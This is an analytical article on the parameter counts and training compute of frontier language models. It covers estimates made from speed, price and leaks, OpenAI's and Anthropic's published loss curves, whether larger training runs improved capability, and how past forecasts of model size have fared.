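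The newer small models still trail larger ones on knowledge and the hardest tasks. V4-Flash matches V4-Pro in reasoning if it can think for longer, but does worse on tests of knowledge and difficult agent tasks. V4.1-Flash reasons about as well as Kimi K3, but trails much larger models on scientific agent tasks that need expert knowledge. K2-Horizon, with 23 billion active parameters, ranks first or second among open-weight models on most agent and coding tests, but well below the leaders on advanced physics problems and factual accuracy. This fits the evidence that small models learn skills more easily than they store facts.

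Models released in different years often differ in more than size. Thompson's (2026) table of over 800 models lists OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at 80.1% on the science test GPQA and GPT-4o at 53.6%. The open-weight model has 117 billion parameters and is probably the smaller of the two. But it reasons at length before answering and GPT-4o doesn't, which could explain much of the gap.

GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, runs tokens through some of its layers repeatedly and reportedly performs like a model with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Using a parameter three times takes three times the arithmetic, so the active parameter count of such a model understates its computation per token.

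### Estimating size from speed and price

A model that writes quickly is probably small, because the chips have to read its active parameters for every token. Erdil used this to estimate the size of GPT-4o in December 2024:

1. Start with GPT-4's reported size of 1.8 trillion parameters.
2. Use an internal Epoch AI model of serving costs to calculate how fast and how cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 an hour each, could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it.
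3. Compare the results with GPT-4o's speed of 100 to 150 tokens a second and its price of $10 per million output tokens, allowing for a profit margin.

The best match was a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters. Erdil said this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion.

An estimate from memory speed alone gives a similar result. A server with eight H200 chips reads 38.4 terabytes a second. At 8 bits per parameter, GPT-4 would take up 1.8 terabytes and need two such servers. If a busy service has to read almost all the experts, each token takes at least 47 milliseconds, which limits a user to 21 tokens a second. A model an eighth as large would take 6 milliseconds per token and could write 170 tokens a second.

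However, the result depends on engineering choices that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. If the full-size GPT-4 used 4-bit storage and drafting that tripled its speed, the same calculation would put its maximum speed at 128 tokens a second. That is within GPT-4o's range, although reading caches and moving data between chips would slow it down. Erdil's factor-of-two margin of error may therefore be too narrow.

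Price is a weaker constraint on estimates of model size. Eight H200 chips cost $24 an hour, and selling 2.4 million output tokens at $10 per million would cover that. This is 667 tokens a second, or fewer than six users at 120 tokens a second each. A server can normally handle many more users, so OpenAI could have charged this price for models of quite different sizes, though its profit would have differed.

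Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at about 60 tokens a second, and cost $15 per million output tokens. Erdil thought a highly optimised service might just break even running a model as large as GPT-4 at that speed and price. Since Anthropic probably charges well above cost, Sonnet should be considerably smaller than GPT-4. It also slowed only a little with 100,000 tokens of context. Erdil guessed that it had 400 billion parameters but gave no margin of error.

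Estimates of training compute are hard to reconcile with these sizes. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters and used all of them for every token, that would correspond to a plausible 32 trillion training tokens. If it used only an eighth of its parameters for each token, as GPT-4 reportedly did, the figure would be about 250 trillion, which is implausible. GPT-4o may be denser or larger than Erdil's method suggests, or the compute estimate may be too high. Epoch AI inferred the compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tried on models with known compute. For DeepSeek-V2, a sparse model, the method gave 4.6 times the true value.

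Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This contradicts Erdil's view that Sonnet was probably distilled from such a model, but doesn't affect the size estimate.

### Price as the only clue

Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, tested how well a model's size can be estimated from its price alone. They collected data on about 276 models as of April 2026, although not every entry had both a size and a price. Among models of known size, the correlation between parameter count and input price rose from 0.38 for 2024 to 0.80 for 2026. They fitted a curve for each year to estimate the sizes of closed models.

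| Model | Input price per million tokens | Estimated parameters (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | 1.6 trillion (0.2–12 trillion) |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | 74 trillion (10–530 trillion) |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 11 trillion (3.5–38 trillion) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5.00 | 46 trillion (14–150 trillion) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21.00 | 145,000 trillion (20,000–1,000,000 trillion) |

GPT-5.2 costs less than GPT-5.4, but its estimated size is more than six times as large, only because it dates from December 2025 and so is estimated from the 2025 curve. Doubling the price multiplies the estimated size by about eight on the 2025 curve and four on the 2026 curve.

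Premoli and colleagues accept that the estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro is probably wrong, because the model's price is far outside the range of their data. Most of the other estimates have the same problem, since the largest open-weight models had only about 1 trillion parameters when the researchers collected the data.

Their method also overestimates the sizes of expensive models. They fitted price as a function of size and then reversed the formula, which exaggerates differences in size when the data are this scattered. By their own statistics for 2026, fitting size as a function of price would make the estimated size only about 2.2 times as large when the price doubles. Profit margins add to the overestimate. Several companies often compete to host the same open-weight model, which keeps its price near cost, but only a closed model's developer and its partners can sell it, so they can charge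 more.

### The Grok disclosures

xAI is unusual among developers of closed models because its chief executive, Elon Musk, talks about their sizes. At an investment conference on November 14, 2025, Musk said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters and that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a 3-trillion-parameter model. Musk did not give active parameter counts.

xAI had still not released Grok 5 on December 7, 2026, according to 凤凰网, although it had planned to do so in the first quarter of the year. In April Musk said that the company was training seven models, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but not which would become Grok 5. On November 10 Musk suggested that Grok 5 might need another two or three months. Its final size, active parameter count and training compute remain unpublished.

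Meanwhile xAI went back to much smaller Grok models for everyday use, if the reported figures are right, even though it was planning one with 10 trillion parameters. In June 2026 it finished training a 1.5-trillion-parameter model, about three times the size of the one then in service, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). This implies that the model in service had about 500 billion parameters, a sixth of Musk's figure for Grok 4. xAI based Grok 4.5 on the new model, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*.

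Musk's disclosure also allows a rare test of outside estimates. Before it, Thompson had used prices, test scores and the hardware available to xAI to estimate that Grok 3 and Grok 4 each had 3 trillion parameters. The two share a base model, so this counts as one correct estimate. Thompson also gets private information from several laboratories, so it is hard to tell how much the public clues contributed.

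The figure of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3 is hard to reconcile with a very sparse design. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and this is one of nine estimates to which it gives its top grade. If Grok 3 used an eighth of its parameters for each token, it would have trained on about 200 trillion tokens, more than five times the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3. Grok 3 may have used a much larger share of its parameters, or trained on the same text many times.

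### Closed models since GPT-4

The next table lists these statements with the main leak and Thompson's estimates for two later models. Thompson's figures have a margin of error of at least 50% in either direction, so an estimate of 3 trillion represents a range of at least about 1.5 to 4.5 trillion.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | leaked | The Decoder |
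| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 200 billion | estimated | Erdil |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 400 billion | estimated | Erdil |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3 trillion | stated by Musk | Thompson |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3 trillion | stated by Musk | Thompson |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 trillion | estimated | Thompson |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 5 trillion | estimated | Thompson |
| Grok 4.5 | June 2026 (private beta) | 1.5 trillion | stated by Musk | Free Press Journal |
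| Grok 5 | not released | 6 trillion | stated by Musk | 凤凰网 |

The fall in parameter counts in 2023 and 2024 appears only among closed models, and the figures for it come from a leak and two estimates. Open-weight models grew, from BLOOM's 176 billion parameters in 2022 to Llama 3.1's 405 billion in 2024. GPT-4o is very likely smaller than GPT-4, because it was so much faster and cheaper, even if the reduction was less than Erdil thought.

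Total parameters have certainly grown since the end of 2024 in open-weight models. For xAI, the evidence of growth is Musk's statements, and the growth was uneven. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, outsiders have to infer it. Thompson supports the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 by citing a similar result from the first version of Li's knowledge test, but Li has since heavily revised that method. Li's current estimate for the next model, Opus 4.7, is 0.7 trillion parameters, while the price study's is 46 trillion.

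Analysts disagree about the size of GPT-5. One outside analyst estimates 300 to 900 billion parameters, reasoning that OpenAI needed a model that could run on its many older servers and that Chinese developers had shown how much a model of that size could do. Another estimates about 2 trillion, arguing that OpenAI already had enough newer chips and could serve its smaller models on the old ones. The second analyst also cites a 2026 presentation by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, which included a "GPT-MoE" with 2 trillion parameters and the same context lengths as GPT-5. The first analyst thinks Nvidia was using a stand-in modelled on the original GPT-4.

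No developer of a leading closed model has published its active parameter count, the number of parameters used per token. The leak about GPT-4 implies about 222 billion, and no later leak has been as detailed. If Claude Opus 4.6 does have 5 trillion parameters, it would use 625 billion per token at a sparsity ratio (total to active parameters) of 8, and 167 billion at a ratio of 30. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the leading closed models now use more or fewer parameters per token than GPT-4 did.

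## Whether larger training runs paid off at the frontier

Developers of the leading models publish far more test scores than model sizes. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the group's work, the index estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models evaluated on different tests. The 90% range for recent models is usually 3 to 6 points wide, so a gap of one or two points means little. All index scores below are Epoch AI's unless stated otherwise.

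### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without giving its size or training compute. Outside analysts regard it as a much bigger pretraining run than GPT-4o. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from late 2025, many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. (That is the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

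GPT-4.5 scored better than its reputation suggests. It reached 137.6, about 8 points above the GPT-4o of three months earlier and higher than any previous model that answered without reasoning first. The best models of that kind had been gaining about 6 points a year, so the larger run gave OpenAI more than a year of ordinary progress. Its lead over competitors was much smaller, with Claude 3.6 Sonnet at 134.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, at 135.8.

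Reasoning models had already scored higher than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 141.8. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which matched GPT-4.5 at a small fraction of the price. The larger run produced a better model, but OpenAI could get more capability for less money by other means.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. It said that a third, Behemoth, was still in training and had served as a teacher for Maverick. Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters and almost 2 trillion in total. Meta never released it, so outsiders couldn't check Meta's favourable early scores.

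Behemoth was a large model, but its training run was not especially large. Meta said it trained the Llama 4 models on more than 30 trillion tokens. Training Behemoth on 30 trillion tokens would have taken about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 1.4 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B, although Behemoth had nearly five times as many total parameters.

The models that Meta did release were unremarkable. Maverick scored 133.0, which was 4 points more than Llama 3.1 405B but no better than DeepSeek-V3 from the previous December. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 had already reached 137.1. Maverick's score is weak evidence of Behemoth's capability, because a student model can perform much worse than its teacher.

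As Behemoth shows, developers can shelve a large model that disappoints them, so it never gets an index score. The released models therefore probably make large runs look more successful than they are.

### GPT-5

According to Transformer, each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that trend. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 scored 150.0, more than 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a system that automatically switches between answering quickly and thinking for longer.

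A shortage of chips is one likely reason for the smaller run. Training GPT-4 reportedly took about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and You estimates that an H100 is about three times as good. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is 48 times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so at the same efficiency it would have needed about 400,000 H100s for three months. You's minimum was 200,000. OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and by one estimate 44% of its computing power went to serving users. Even 200,000 would have taken most of what was left for training and experiments.

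Reinforcement learning was also cheaper. By spending a modest amount to teach an existing model to reason, OpenAI could get gains similar to those from a much larger pretraining run. Transformer adds that OpenAI was under pressure to release a better model soon and couldn't wait a year for more chips.

xAI did make a very large run. Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times its estimate for GPT-4, but Grok 3 scored only 139.1. Grok 4, with the same base model and more reinforcement learning, reached 146.9, still 3 points behind GPT-5. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. Grok 4.5 then scored 153.9 in July 2026, though Musk's figures make its base model half the size of Grok 4's.

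These comparisons show that a smaller run can produce a better model if the developer has improved other things, but GPT-5 might still have gained from a larger run.

### Claude Mythos and the large models of 2026

Anthropic hasn't published the size or training compute of Claude Mythos, its most capable line. Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release. Anthropic also has its own version of Epoch's capability index, based on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Epoch AI warns that scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

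Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic's best publicly available line, scored 162.5 on the public index in June 2026, the highest score at the time. Six weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 at half the price per token. The difference is far smaller than the margin of error, so if Fable is the larger model, the index shows no clear benefit from its size. The larger size may still help on long or difficult tasks that the index measures poorly.

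Open-weight models are better for checking whether larger training runs paid off, because their sizes are known. Two developers improved their models at the same size for a while, then moved to a larger size.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 140.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion | 148.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 157.3 |
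| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion | 146.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 149.2 |

Moonshot and DeepSeek each gained a little over one point a month without adding parameters. At that rate, Moonshot would have gained about 6.5 points between K2.5 and K3. With the larger K3, it gained 9.1, about 2.6 points more. DeepSeek would have gained 5.7 points by the release of V4-Pro but gained only 2.8. At the end of July, an update of DeepSeek's much smaller V4-Flash scored 154.4, 5 points more than V4-Pro.

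Moonshot's model became 2.8 times as large and DeepSeek's 2.4 times, but neither improved clearly more than its company's models were already improving by other means. The comparison is rough, because the baseline is a trend through only two points and the differences are close to the margin of error.

### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026 OpenAI released figures that separate pretraining from later stages. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare their models' pretraining loss and use it to set shared safety limits. As a first step, he published the loss of OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training.

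overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures, and 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) gives the loss of the newest, unreleased model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's response, lists the loss of several other models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index. The third column of the table converts the loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

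| Model | Loss | Probability of correct token | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| First model with groundbreaking mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% | – |
| Unreleased model | 0.732 | 48% | – |

GPT-4.5's larger training run clearly lowered its loss. It predicted the code better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index, because o3 had learned to reason. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which suggests that they share a pretrained model or have very similar ones, yet o1 scored 15.5 points higher. The loss doesn't reflect that improvement because, as Pachocki notes, letting a model reason doesn't lower its loss.

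Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In that time the public index rose by 27 points. GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5 but scores 21 points higher. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. Pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3, and loss then fell steeply through GPT-6.2.

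OpenAI acknowledges that the test set for these measurements is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the Oxford researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but is concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o splitting text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If tokens became 5% longer on average, a model that predicted the text as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.956 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change could therefore hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

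The test also covers only code, so a developer could lower this loss by putting more code in the training data, even if the model got no better at predicting other text.

### The acceleration in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

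The factor of seven depends heavily on the slow period before the break. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, but by only 0.006 over the next 14 months, up to GPT-4o. A single line through all the models before 2026 averages a period of fast improvement with a long, very slow one. Part of the later acceleration may therefore be a return to normal after OpenAI's pretraining had stalled.

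gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar argument and criticises METR for leaving this explanation out of its report. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. OpenAI would then have had plenty of unused computing power for one or more larger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been enough, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. The writer doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

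This account fits the timing, but it combines a fix for technical problems, better methods and larger runs, and the loss curve can't show how much each contributed. OpenAI's announcement of its next flagship, *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't show this either. It credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment but doesn't give the model's size or training compute.

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling a model's parameters cut its loss by about 5% when data was plentiful. If that rule held for OpenAI's code, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 through size alone would take about three and a half doublings, or roughly 11 times as many parameters. The rule comes from small models and web text, and OpenAI also improved other things, so this isn't an estimate of how much its models grew.

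Part of the apparent acceleration could also come from a test set that favours newer models. Another possible explanation is that better methods are arriving faster because AI systems now do much of the research at OpenAI. Pachocki expects that the company could see a similar burst of pretraining advances as early as 2027.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining still works, but asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That chart would show whether the newer models lie on the old curve, at larger budgets, or below it. Larger runs would explain the improvement if the models lie on the curve, but better data or methods would have to explain at least part of it if they lie below.

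### Anthropic's response

Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 scaling-law study at OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a safety limit, because it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning.

Loss has fallen over time at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but each company measures it with its own code. According to oaoage, only the slopes can be compared, not the values. Anthropic's figures, like OpenAI's, show a mismatch between loss and capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index.

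Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, though compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

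backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic as adding that many of the models used considerably less than that, and reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov thinks that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, while Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 may have used more.

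If Nesov is right, the range of training budgets behind successful models is striking.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (Epoch AI's estimate) | 126.2 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ (Epoch AI's estimate) | 139.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | probably under 10²⁶ | 155.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | unpublished, possibly over 10²⁶ | 162.5 |

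Opus 4.6 would have scored 16 points more than Grok 3 with less than a quarter of the compute. This is strong evidence that a large run isn't enough to build a leading model, and that a very large one wasn't necessary in early 2026. But Anthropic may have kept its largest runs for its most capable models, in which case it evidently thought the extra compute was worth paying for.

A limit on training compute also does little to constrain a model's size. If Opus 4.6 has 5 trillion parameters, as Thompson estimates, a sparsity ratio of 8 would make 625 billion of them active. It could then train on up to 27 trillion tokens without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, so a model of that size is consistent with Kaplan's statement.

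### Gains from reasoning and efficiency

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the best score among models that don't reason before answering. This difference is the strongest argument that larger pretraining runs were not the main source of recent progress.

Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, so the faster progress it found may not be due to reasoning alone. Progress didn't speed up on one of the four measures it examined, which is based on a test called WeirdML V2. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on.

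In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the writer nostalgebraist argues that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, but that Anthropic's comparable speed-up came only in late 2025. Many people credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suggests that it may instead have come from the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier. If so, the speed-up at each company would be a one-time increase.

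*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms make training compute about six times as effective each year. At that rate, developers could match a model's capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute, and the gains over three years would multiply to a factor of about 216. By comparison, an increase from GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 to 10²⁶ in 2026 is only 4.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency would account for more than three-quarters of the combined growth, which fits Kaplan's judgement that algorithms dominated.

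The estimate depends on knowing how much compute each model used. If outsiders have overestimated the compute used for the newest models in particular, as Kaplan's remarks suggest, they have attributed too much of the progress to compute, and efficiency has improved faster than sixfold a year.

A controlled experiment gives a much lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public text dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave the same benefit as using 12 times the compute, and better recipes gave the same benefit as using 3.7 times. Together, they were equivalent to a 44-fold increase in compute over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

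The two estimates measure different things. Patel and Han looked only at pretraining with public methods and data, and their largest runs used about a ten-millionth of the compute of a leading model. They point out that careful selection of text may help small models most, and that many improvements in model design were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses the same effect. Many new methods help little at small compute budgets but much more at large ones, so an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can miss much of their value.

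### Separating parameter count from everything else

Companies usually change the size, training data, algorithms and reinforcement learning together when they release a new flagship model. GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4o, but it came out nine months after the first version of GPT-4o and probably had better data. GPT-5 had a smaller pretraining run than GPT-4.5, but it was also trained to reason. No statistical method can isolate the effect of size when each model has one score and four or more unknown changes.

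The categories of compute and algorithms also overlap. Ant Group's sparse model, for example, used about a seventh of the compute of a dense model and did slightly better, but it had nearly three times as many parameters. An analysis that separates compute from algorithms would count the whole saving as algorithmic progress, although the method works by adding parameters, most of which are inactive for any given token. Model size could therefore still have contributed a lot, despite the finding that algorithms dominated.

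Families of open-weight models come closest to isolating the effect of scale, because their developers train several sizes at about the same time with similar methods and data. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 115.4, the 70-billion one 125.5 and the 405-billion one 129.0. The largest model had almost six times as many parameters as the 70-billion one and used about six times the training compute, but scored only 3.5 points higher, a gain the best reasoning models make in three months. Llama 3.3 70B, released five months after Llama 3.1, closed 2 points of that gap with the same number of parameters as the earlier 70-billion model.

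That comparison is also limited because the 405B model used more training compute as well as more parameters, and because none of these models had the extensive reinforcement learning of a modern reasoning model. A larger pretrained model might gain more from that stage, and this advantage would appear only afterwards.

A proper test would train models of perhaps four sizes with the same tokenizer, mix of text and architecture. Finding the best model for a fixed training budget would require giving every model the same training compute, so the smaller ones would see more tokens. Each would then go through the same reinforcement learning, once with the same number of tasks and once with the same amount of compute, since each attempt takes more compute with a larger model. Testing the models at the same cost per answer would show which size performs best for that cost. Testing them again with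 enough computation that further reasoning no longer helps would show which is most capable regardless of cost, though for that comparison the larger models should also get enough text and compute to train fully.

Researchers would have to vary total and active parameters separately to tell whether a larger model did better because it stored more or because it did more computation per token.

A leading company has enough compute for such a test. Four runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take less than half the compute of one run of 10²⁶, not counting reinforcement learning. Because some methods work better at larger scale, researchers would need to repeat the test at two or more compute budgets to see whether the best model size changes. Companies already run smaller comparisons of this kind before choosing the size of a flagship model, but they rarely publish the results.

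## How forecasts of model size have fared

In 2021 two chip executives forecast language models with 100 trillion parameters. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, reportedly had 1.8 trillion. Later forecasters were more careful, but outsiders can't score most of their forecasts because the leading companies keep model sizes secret. Leaks and rough estimates can reveal an error of a factor of 50, but they are too imprecise to reveal one of a factor of two.

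### 100 trillion parameters

Nvidia's chief executive said in an April 2021 keynote that model sizes were doubling every two and a half months, and he expected multi-trillion-parameter models in 2022 and "100 trillion+ parameter models by 2023" (Huang, 2021). His slide showed seven models, from ELMo (94 million parameters, 2018) to GPT-3 (175 billion, 2020). Sizes had doubled almost 11 times in about 27 months, which matches the rate he gave. Reaching 100 trillion parameters from GPT-3's size would take about nine more doublings. At his rate, counting from the day of the speech, that would have happened in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4.

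The keynote also contained a reason for doubt. Huang said that a trillion-parameter model would take three to four months to train on Selene, Nvidia's supercomputer, then the fifth fastest in the world. A dense model a hundred times as large would take at least 25 years on Selene, even if it were trained on no more text. Finishing in a few months would require a hundred Selenes. Selene consists of four systems of a type that Nvidia sold for up to $60 million each, so a hundred Selenes might have cost $24 billion.

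The forecast for 2022 came true only in a narrow sense. By late 2021, researchers had described experimental sparse models with several trillion parameters, but none was a leading model.

Four months after the keynote, Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* that, from talking to OpenAI, he expected GPT-4 to have the same number of parameters, about 100 trillion, and not to be ready for several years. That month Cerebras announced a system for models of up to 120 trillion parameters, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021). Both executives were therefore selling hardware for the very large models they forecast.

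The forecast of GPT-4's size spread after other people dropped its qualifications. Alberto Romero writes in *GPT-4*, published in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, that he presented the number as fact in a headline in September 2021. Altman denied it at an online meetup soon afterwards, but Romero didn't publish a correction until April 2022. After ChatGPT came out that November, pictures of a tiny GPT-3 beside an enormous GPT-4 went viral, and two of them reached 5 million views on Twitter. In January 2023 Altman called the figure "complete bullshit", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*. Judging by the leaked size, the figure was 56 times too high.

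### Other forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, made a much more accurate forecast. In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), he told a year-by-year story of the future and warned that many of its details were invented. In the story, the biggest models of 2023 have about half a trillion parameters. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 had more than three times as many in total but used less than half as many for each token, so the forecast was too low by the first measure and too high by the second.

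Kokotajlo expected no substantially bigger models in 2024, and at most about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a single training run. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but one outside estimate for that year's leading run is 2 × 10²⁶. In the story's version of 2025, models have "trillions of parameters" and developers are more interested in letting them run longer before they answer. Both that year's reasoning models and Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 4 fit this description.

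The story doesn't explain how models got from half a trillion parameters to trillions. Kokotajlo said in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the trillions came from extrapolating the growth of earlier models. Collier objected that companies did train some bigger models in 2024, and Kokotajlo agreed.

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Gwern predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that "parameter scaling halts" and that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest dense model. Gwern based this on DeepMind's Chinchilla results, which had shown that models this large needed far more training text. Since then, no leading model known to be dense has been larger than PaLM.

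The Chinchilla results alone don't justify Gwern's prediction. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model of PaLM's size is compute-optimal at about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta exceeded that in 2024. Developers with more compute had a reason to build larger dense models, but they chose sparse designs or trained smaller models for longer. The forecast was right partly because developers adopted mixture-of-experts models, a sparse design that still hadn't convinced Gwern in 2022.

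The most systematic study of the period is *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022). From data on 238 notable models, they calculated that model size had grown about eightfold a year since 2018, assuming a single trend. They thought fitting smaller and larger models separately might describe the data better. Models below 20 billion parameters were growing about threefold a year, while those above 70 billion showed no trend. Very few models fell between those sizes, and a gap that wide appeared by chance in only about one in 100,000 simulations.

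If the largest models had grown eightfold a year from PaLM's size in April 2022, they would have had about 3,600 trillion parameters by July 2026. The largest open-weight model of that month, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion. Growth from PaLM to Kimi K3 was 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, within the range of −0.4 to 0.2 that Villalobos and colleagues gave for the large models. They never forecast the size of the largest model, but their data already contained evidence that the largest models had stopped growing.

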